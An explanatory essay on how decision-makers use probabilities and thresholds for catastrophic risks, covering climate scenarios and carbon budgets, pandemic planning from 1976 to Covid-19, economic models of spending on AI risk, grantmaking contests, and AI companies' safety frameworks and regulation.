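A scenario with very high emissions explores what would happen if they occurred, so it isn't wrong in the way that a forecast of them would have been. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap in expected warming between RCP8.5's successor and today's policies to real progress, and the rest to a starting point that was never likely. High temperatures remain possible even with lower emissions. Under the new high scenario, there is still a 1 in 20 chance of more than 4.4°C of warming by 2100, close to the old one's central estimate of 4.7°C. Anyone designing a building to last a century has reason to consider warming that high.

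The new scenarios have no probabilities either. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that calculating them requires subjective judgements on which researchers disagree. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also warn readers not to treat the medium scenario as the most likely, though some probably will, given how RCP8.5 was used.

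### Carbon budgets

Climate researchers have also produced quantities that people can use in decisions more directly. The remaining carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying under a stated temperature. It works because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so the timing of emissions matters much less than the total. In simplified form,

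budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − warming from other gases) / warming per tonne.

Suppose the subtractions leave room for 0.225°C of further warming from carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that each trillion tonnes adds 0.45°C, which gives a budget of 500 billion tonnes. If each trillion tonnes adds 0.56°C instead, the budget is only 400 billion. A government that wants a better chance of staying within its temperature limit therefore has to plan for a more sensitive climate and accept a smaller budget.

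The IPCC's budgets of 2021, counted from the start of 2020, were as follows, in billions of tonnes.

| Temperature limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2°C | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so by the end of 2026 it will have used nearly all of the 300 billion tonne budget. Raising the chance of staying below 2°C from 50% to 67% shrinks the budget by 200 billion tonnes, or five years of current emissions. Scientists calculate the budget for whatever level of risk politicians choose to accept. Each budget could be higher or lower by 220 billion tonnes or more, depending on cuts in methane and other gases. Countries must still decide how to divide the budget between them, which is the hardest political question.

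### The price of one more tonne

A transport official deciding on a fuel standard needs a different number, because no single standard uses up or saves the world's budget. The social cost of carbon is the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in today's money. Economists project the world's economy and climate, add some extra emissions in one year, and run the projection again. If D₀ is the damage in a future year without the extra tonne and D₁ is the damage with it, then

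social cost = the sum over all future years t of (D₁ − D₀)/(1 + i)^t,

where i is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future losses count for less. This is an intervention effect measured in money. Most of the damage that climate change will do anyway appears in both projections and cancels out.

In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted causes $190 of damage, compared with the government's earlier central estimate of $51. A rule that cost $800 million and avoided 10 million tonnes of emissions would fail a cost-benefit test at the earlier figure, with benefits of $510 million, but pass at the newer one, with benefits of $1.9 billion.

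Much of the disagreement over the social cost of carbon is about the discount rate. A loss of $100 a century from now counts as about $14 today at 2% a year, $5 at 3%, and 12 cents at 7%. The first Trump administration used 3% and 7%, counted only damage inside the United States, and put the cost at $1 to $7 a tonne. In May 2025, the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the figure wherever the law allowed. A quantity designed for decisions can be as contested as a headline probability, although people who argue about a discount rate at least know what they disagree about.

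Estimating the social cost of carbon also requires the probabilities that scenario makers won't supply. An extra tonne does more harm in a hot world than in a mild one, so economists have to weight possible futures by how likely they are. The 2023 estimate did this with probabilistic projections of emissions. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes could dominate the calculation, in which case the answer would depend mainly on how a modeller treated disasters that nobody can estimate well. For an official setting a fuel standard, the price per tonne is still far more useful than a probability of climate catastrophe, because the official can multiply that price by the tonnes of emissions the standard would save.

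### How readers interpret likelihood words

The IPCC writes many of its probabilities in words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the definitions allow, well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely".

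Writing the numbers into the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped people more than showing them the IPCC's table of definitions, which helped little. Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern almost everywhere. An engineer who builds a wall when the probability reaches 7.5% could pay for one that isn't worth its cost if they read "very unlikely" as 25%.

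Wording affects professionals too. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 US county emergency managers about an imaginary forecast of a flood threatening 1,000 homes. Some read that 1 in every 10 homes could suffer severe damage, and others read that there was "a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged". Over 30% of the first group called the losses not at all acceptable, compared with under 15% of the second.

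The researchers treat the two versions as equivalent, but a careful manager might read the first as the loss of about 100 homes and the second as a one-in-ten chance of an unknown amount of damage. Some of the difference in responses may therefore be a sensible reaction to vague wording. That is still a problem for forecasters, because managers would have to act on whichever version they received.

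### Who uses seasonal forecasts

Seasonal forecasts give the probability that the coming months will be wetter, drier, warmer or colder than usual. They should be easier to use than a scenario for 2100 because they cover the near future and forecasters can check them. Bruno Soares and Dessai (2016) report on 75 interviews, held in 2013 and 2014, with European energy companies, water suppliers, transport agencies and other organisations. Fifty of the organisations did not use seasonal forecasts, and the 25 that did had not yet made them part of their routine operations.

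About half of the organisations belonged to a project that promoted the forecasts, so use elsewhere was probably even lower. The most common reason for not using them, given by 14 of the 50, was that they seemed unreliable. This was often a fair judgement, because seasonal forecasts have much less skill in Europe than in the tropics. But ten organisations said the forecasts weren't relevant to their work, and seven didn't know what was available. One organisation planned its work about a year and a half ahead, so a forecast two months before the season was far too late.

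Twelve of the 25 users kept the forecasts at the back of their minds. The other 13 made more use of them. A roads agency, for example, used them when timing its contracts to avoid resurfacing roads in heavy rain. The main things the users had in common were a working relationship with the forecasters and, in many cases, staff who could interpret the data.

In Oregon, where floods are strongly linked to seasonal climate events, Wernstedt and colleagues report that only two of 48 emergency managers had used a seasonal forecast to help decide what to do before a flood season. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Stressors and impacts* describes a successful case in Lane County, where emergency manager Linda Cook combined an outlook for La Niña (a cooling of the Pacific that affects rainfall) with local knowledge of the rivers and persuaded others to prepare. The preparations proved useful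 in the winter of 2011–12. *Using climate forecasts* may generally give forecasts too much credit in such cases, since *Using climate forecasts across a state’s emergency management network* raises the possibility that managers cite a forecast to justify what they would have done anyway.

Accountability is another obstacle. A manager who acts whenever the chance of a flood passes 30% may save money over many years, but up to 70% of the alarms will be followed by no flood. *Encountering the Climate Regime*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, describes fieldwork in several countries where decision-makers found that a single decision that looked wrong afterwards could be intolerable. The UK Met Office tells emergency planners not to commit resources on the basis of its three-month outlooks. Some British water managers thought probabilistic forecasts were more useful for preparing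 for a drought worse than any on record. Governments have prepared for pandemics in a similar way, with mixed results.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that the new virus had spread among recruits. David Sencer, the head of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, over 200 million people, before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March.

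Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, no pandemic had appeared, and doctors had noticed cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among the vaccinated. The government stopped the programme. Later studies estimated about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg examined the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a report for the next administration. The experts who advised Sencer had never told the president how likely they thought a pandemic was. When Neustadt and Fineberg asked them afterwards, the experts gave estimates from about 2% to 20%.

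The missing probability may not have been the main failure. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, roughly as many as the one in 1957, and that vaccinating everyone would have halved the toll. The programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and 10,000 if it was 20%. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, perhaps 100 of them fatal. In terms of lives, at least, vaccinating everyone was better than doing nothing at either end of the experts' range.

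But the government had a third option, which was to order the vaccine in March, store it, and wait for signs that the virus was spreading before giving it to anyone. Sencer's memo combined manufacture and mass vaccination in one decision. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked at what point they should switch from vaccinating everyone to stockpiling, and nobody gave him a clear answer. Neustadt and Fineberg thought this was the right question, and they advised officials to state in advance what new evidence, by what date, would make them change the plan.

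Sencer understood that waiting was risky. The programme took eleven weeks to reach 40 million people, and influenza can cross a country in less time, so a stockpile would have come too late for many people if the virus had returned and spread widely. This argument against waiting was strong in March but weakened as the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak of the virus. An agreed trigger would have required officials to reconsider in September, when the vaccine was nearly ready and had not yet harmed anyone.

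### The UK's 65,000 deaths in 2009

British pandemic planners work from a reasonable worst case, which is a severe but plausible scenario for hospitals and councils to prepare for, not a prediction. In July 2009, as swine flu spread, the government published one in which 30% of people fell ill and 0.35% of those died. In a population of about 61 million, that meant 65,000 deaths. With milder assumptions, the same calculation gave 3,100.

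Newspapers put the 65,000 in their headlines, often as the number of people who "could die". The government cut its worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, as data showed that most infections were mild. In the end the UK recorded 457 deaths.

Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response in 2010. She judged the response, which cost about £1.2 billion, proportionate and effective overall, but found that ministers had wanted firm numbers from modellers when hardly any data existed. She recommended that ministers and senior officials learn the strengths and limits of scientific advice before an emergency.

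The worst case could still have been a reasonable planning figure even though it was 140 times the actual toll, just as home insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire. The more useful criticism was about how easily the government could change course. Only one of its two main vaccine contracts let it cancel orders it no longer needed. Information that arrived in the autumn was worth much more under that contract, because the government could still act on it.

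### Imperial College's comparison of policies

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on Covid-19 that compared deaths under different policies. They estimated that 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything. If the government isolated the sick, quarantined their households and asked people over 70 to limit their contacts, deaths would fall to about 250,000. If it also reduced contacts across the whole population, and did so again whenever intensive care units began to fill, deaths would fall to tens of thousands in most versions of the model.

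A minister could read the effect of each package directly from these figures. The milder one would save some 260,000 lives, and the stricter one around 200,000 more. Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths for a future without any controls or changes in behaviour, which they called unlikely, but critics later mocked the number as a failed forecast. Because frightened people would have stayed at home without being told to, the 260,000 overstates how many lives the milder package would save. The team left out the economic and social costs of each policy, so its figures covered only the benefits.

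According to many accounts, the report caused the UK's lockdown, and the timing seems to fit. On the day it was published, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later he ordered people to stay at home. Ferguson's team had also shared its results with government advisers before publishing them, so their influence could have begun earlier.

Given the same hospital data and news from Italy, the British government would probably have imposed strict measures without the Imperial report, though perhaps some days later. Officials had known since February that a worst case might mean about half a million deaths, and they had not imposed a lockdown in response. On 13 March the government's scientific advisers concluded that the country had more cases than they had thought. Over the following weekend, before the report was published, Johnson's aides told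 him that the existing plan would overwhelm the health service. New data then showed that cases were doubling much faster than the advisers had assumed. Italy and Spain had already locked down.

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the last few days, after data from Italy and the UK doubled their estimate of the need for intensive care. Under the milder package, demand would reach eight times the number of beds available. Their estimate of total deaths without action had hardly moved, but the change in the expected results of the government's preferred policy was enough to make that policy look impossible.

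In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that a lockdown on 16 March, a week earlier than Johnson imposed it, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. That estimate also comes from a model and can't be checked by observation, but it concerns the timing of the lockdown, which Johnson could have changed.

### Planning around one worst case

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised the UK's planning before the pandemic. The UK had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic, and for one severe version of it. The government's 2017 National Risk Register, its public list of possible emergencies, described an influenza pandemic in which half the population fell ill and up to 750,000 people died. For other new infectious diseases, it described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was one of these other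 diseases, but it spread on the scale described for influenza.

Influenza planning also assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading. Planners therefore concentrated on preparing for the consequences, for example by stockpiling antiviral drugs and finding space for the dead, and gave too little thought to border measures, mass testing or tracing the contacts of infected people. The worst case described how bad a pandemic could be once it had spread, but nobody had asked how much each measure might reduce the toll.

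A single worst case does let hundreds of councils and hospitals prepare for the same event, and a hospital that can cope with a severe pandemic can cope with a mild one. This reasoning holds for beds, which help in almost any outbreak, but not for measures that depend on the kind of disease. Antiviral drugs for influenza do nothing against a coronavirus, and contact tracing works much better against a disease with a long incubation period than against influenza, which often passes to the next person within two or three days.

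The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and give more attention to preventing emergencies, alongside coping with them. A council can use a planning figure of 750,000 deaths nationally to work out how much mortuary space it needs, but to decide whether to train contact tracers, it needs estimates of deaths with and without them for several diseases.

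## Budgets, grants and careers

A finance minister dividing money between AI, pandemics and asteroids could use headline probabilities to decide where to spend the next billion pounds if that sum removed the same fraction of any risk and each disaster would do equal harm. The money should then go to the most likely disaster. The same reasoning could guide a foundation choosing grants or a graduate choosing a career, but money and effort may not remove similar fractions of different risks.

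### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate a budget from a probability. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies count as the benefit of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). In the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

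In Jones's model, the best budget satisfies

s/(1 − s) = e × p × V,

where s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, p is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for e, 1% for p and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

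Both e and p change as spending grows, so Jones adds a formula for the risk that remains. If a country spends y years' worth of GDP in total, the risk is

p(y) = p₀ × [1 − f + f × (1 − g)^y].

Here p₀ is the risk without spending, f is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and g is the fraction of that removable part that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years, with f and g both at 50%. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the optimal share when one input changes.

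| Input | Baseline | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Fraction money could remove (f) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that removed by a year's GDP (g) | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

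The risk, the removable fraction and the value of a life affect the justified budget only through their product, so halving any one of them has the same effect. A 10% risk of which money could remove a twentieth justifies the same budget as a 1% risk of which it could remove half. The removable fraction, f, is the least certain of the three. Economists have studied the value of a life for decades and researchers have at least surveyed opinions on the risk, but Jones had no measurements of f or g and took the middle of the possible range. A higher g can even lower the budget, because the same reduction in risk then takes less money.

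Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that even a 1% risk justifies large sums.

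These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mistake appears to be in the units, because the model compares the value of a life with one year of spending instead of ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Recommended spending then falls to zero in the baseline and in most of the random runs. It is above zero only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and reaches 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

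The headline figure therefore matters more in the corrected model. Hubinger's 10% risk for the next decade would justify an enormous programme, while a 2% risk would justify none. But if money could remove only a tenth of the risk, even the 10% figure would not justify a programme.

A 1% risk could still justify Jones's more modest proposal of spending 1% of GDP for ten years. This would cost each person about $8,500, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points. Jones's formula implies a fall of only about 0.03 points, but it doesn't treat the first dollars spent as especially effective. In practice, the first few billion dollars would probably fund the most promising projects and do much more good per dollar than the average.

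It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how companies develop AI. A government can't easily set a safety budget separately from the pace of development. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, which Jones's minimum would roughly match.

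Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Including a future population as large as the present one raises the original recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not justify spending on catastrophe prevention by appealing to the interests of future generations, because the same argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more.

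### Several catastrophes at once

A budget for AI that is correct when AI is considered alone could be wrong for a country that faces other dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to halve people's future consumption unless prevented. People would give up as much as 40% of their present and future consumption to prevent either one. Prevention costs 35% for each, so each project passes a cost-benefit test alone. But once people have paid for one, they would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs, so they should prevent only one.

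The second project is worth less because the first has already made people poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They will also be richer in the future than they would have been with both disasters, so they can bear the remaining one more easily.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven catastrophes, not including AI. Preventing each would cost between 1% and 4% of consumption, and the benefit exceeded the cost for all seven. With moderate risk aversion, the best choice was to prevent five and leave out climate change and earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, the best choice added climate change, because a climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe, and dropped bioterrorism and storms.

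A government therefore can't run Jones's model separately for AI, pandemics and nuclear war and add up the answers, whose total might exceed the country's whole economy. It has to compare packages of projects. This matters less for a foundation, because its grants are too small to change how rich a country is, and Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual test works for small projects.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

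For some decisions, the probability of a disaster is close to the effect of the intervention. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) examines one such decision, which affects grants for improving scientific institutions. Matt Clancy was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But science may also let more people engineer deadly viruses.

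Clancy assumes that an extra year's worth of science would bring this dangerous period forward by a year. That would add one more year of danger, so the risk that the grant adds is roughly the yearly probability of disaster in that period. He derived this probability from forecasts in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

Deaths short of extinction don't change the answer. Faster science would remain worthwhile unless engineered viruses killed more than about 0.13% to 0.15% of people a year. The superforecasters' forecasts imply about 0.002%, and the experts' imply about 0.04%. For extinction, the answer depends on whose forecast one uses and on the value of humanity's long-term future. The last column shows how valuable that future would have to be, in years of the present world's wellbeing, for faster science to do more harm than good.

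| Forecasters | Yearly chance of extinction | Break-even value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

Few decisions depend as directly on a forecast of extinction as whether to speed up science. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another thousand years should welcome faster science if the superforecasters are right about extinction risk and oppose it if the experts are.

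Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. One reason is that participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. Another is that forecasters worried about AI were pessimistic in general, giving higher probabilities even to catastrophes from asteroids and volcanoes. He also cites a 2014 study in which experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks with biological weapons from 2013 to 2022, but apparently only one occurred. The study is weak evidence, because even if the experts were exactly right, there would be one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

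A 75% chance that the superforecasters are right doesn't justify ignoring the experts. Averaging the two risks, weighted by Clancy's own confidence, gives a break-even value of roughly 500 to 2,300 years, much closer to the experts' figure. Clancy has other reasons for optimism, such as the possibility that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing down would achieve nothing. But he chooses not to combine everything into one answer, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. He recommends paying for faster science and for protection against its dangers as separate goals. That suits a foundation with money for both but is less useful to a donor who can afford only one.

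### The Future Fund contest

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published the probabilities that would change its giving. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of its estimates to one of these thresholds.

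| Question | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | none |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. Entrants knew from these thresholds how far the fund's estimates would have to move, but not which grants it would then make or cancel, so the thresholds did not provide the list that Putera wanted. The contest also had no question about which safety projects work, although a funder that cut its estimate from 15% to 7% might still want to support the best ones.

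The Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists several entries. In one, Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, set out counterarguments to the usual case for extinction risk. In another, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over through brilliant strategy.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argued for a figure low enough to win the largest prize. Bates surveyed 42 people about six steps that would lead to catastrophe if AGI were invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, close to the fund's 15%. Bates then allowed for uncertainty about each step, reached a best estimate of 1.6%, and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

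A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But there are four equally likely combinations, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four risks are below 10%, because one unlikely step is enough to make the catastrophe unlikely.

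Bates is right that the typical case can be much safer than the average suggests. But a funder deciding on protection needs the average, which is still 25% for the four risks, so the 1.6% was a poor reason for the Future Fund to cut its spending on safety. Bates also drew a better conclusion, that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and thought that most worthwhile safety projects would remain worthwhile.

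The Future Fund never tested its thresholds. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 on nearly the same questions, with $225,000 in prizes. Its judges, who all worked there, gave estimates from about 5% to 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. That range is wider than the Future Fund's band of 7% to 35%, so Open Philanthropy had people working together whose estimates fell on both sides of thresholds the Future Fund considered decisive. They may have wanted different grants, but they could run a grant programme without agreeing on a probability.

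Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Bates won one of the third prizes, worth $25,000. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for the persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Most of the winning essays were sceptical of the danger, as one would expect when the contest sought challenges to those views, but they don't seem to have changed the judges' estimates much.

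The tournament may have influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. The institute says the tournament helped prompt a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Forecasters had predicted that models would soon reach the top of most existing tests, and progress on those tests explained little of their disagreement about AI's effects. A funder could conclude that better tests were needed without deciding between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, which is a reason for caution about its claim, but the published call does cite the tournament.

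### Choosing a career

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that he did so both because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined its scientific advisory panel.

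Gowers explains the case for the institute by calculating that mathematicians would save over eight million lives in expectation if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%. That figure is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, they save about 800,000 lives in expectation. The eight million is also the combined effect of all the mathematicians, so one person who joins them would account for only part of it.

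The headline probability matters most to someone choosing between AI safety and a different cause. Suppose a mathematician could save 100 lives over a career by taking a well-paid job and donating to malaria charities. To do as much good in AI safety, she would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 80 million. If the risk is 10%, that means removing one part in 8 million of it. If the risk is 1%, it means removing one part in 800,000.

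Her estimate of her own contribution could easily vary by more than a factor of ten. She might prove a theorem that makes AI systems safer, or she might take a job that an equally good candidate would have filled. Asking employers how hard it is to find people like her could be more useful than another month of reading about p(doom).

The headline probability is little help in choosing a job once someone has decided to work on AI risk. Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term. Someone who could work on either has to compare how much difference they would make in each. Doubling the overall risk would double the value of both jobs if each still removed the same fraction of it, so it wouldn't change which job is more valuable.

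Gowers had avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared what he might then have to do. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He joined the panel without settling on a number, partly because he didn't know how worried to be. Giving occasional advice takes him little time or effort, so even a low estimate would justify it. Tsimerman gave up far more, but he also doubted the future of his research, which would have been a reason to leave even if he had thought AI was safe.

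## The thresholds that AI companies and regulators use

The leading AI companies have published documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out what would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to name thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most such measures remain voluntary.

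The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not use a probability of catastrophe as a trigger, and neither do the main rules in Europe and California.

### What the companies measure

All three companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they require specific safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table shows how these versions treat two dangers that all three cover.

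| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | AI gives novices meaningful extra help in making a known threat | AI helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI makes progress twice as fast | "High": AI is like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": AI improves itself without people | AI could replace any AI research team at Google at similar cost, or has substantially sped up progress |
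| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Safeguards the company has planned, and a report on whether the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Review of a written safety case before release |

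Several of these thresholds describe a change in risk. Google DeepMind asks about added harm, and OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Each is an intervention effect of releasing the model, but the companies have not quantified it. Someone who thinks a release would raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic from 0.3% to 0.4% couldn't tell from the policy whether that increase is significant.

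Anthropic has loosened its commitments about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model beyond a threshold only with the required safeguards. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. OpenAI kept its requirements but allowed itself to relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

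Test results have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A capability threshold is easier to apply than a probability of extinction only when the tests produce clear results.

### The rules in Europe and California

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The strictest part covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For these models, companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk they identify, in numbers, scores or words. They also define their own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do,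 and decide which tiers are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they must not release the model until they have reduced it.

The code comes closer than the company frameworks to requiring a probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't limit how high that probability can be. One company could accept a 1% chance of catastrophe while another rejected a 0.01% chance, and a regulator would have to judge their reasoning.

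California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Delphi study of AI risks used a threshold of one million deaths, which is 20,000 times higher. The law gives no figure for how likely the harm has to be. The largest developers must publish a framework, explain how they set their capability thresholds, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

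California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a company with lenient thresholds can comply by following them. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators have mostly made companies' existing promises enforceable and let the companies choose how much risk to accept.

### Risk thresholds as a basis for capability thresholds

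Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that somebody should openly choose an acceptable level of risk. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or expected size of harm. One of their examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. This rule limits the risk the system adds, so people don't need to agree on the total risk from cybercrime.

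They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. But they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds and could use them more directly if the estimates improved.

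Luca Righetti's model of bioterrorism shows how a regulator might convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make influenza by 10 percentage points, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about 0.85 points. Suppose the regulator will accept a rise of only 0.1 points in that chance. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of capable graduates, the capability threshold is a rise of about 1.2 points in the share of graduates able to make influenza.

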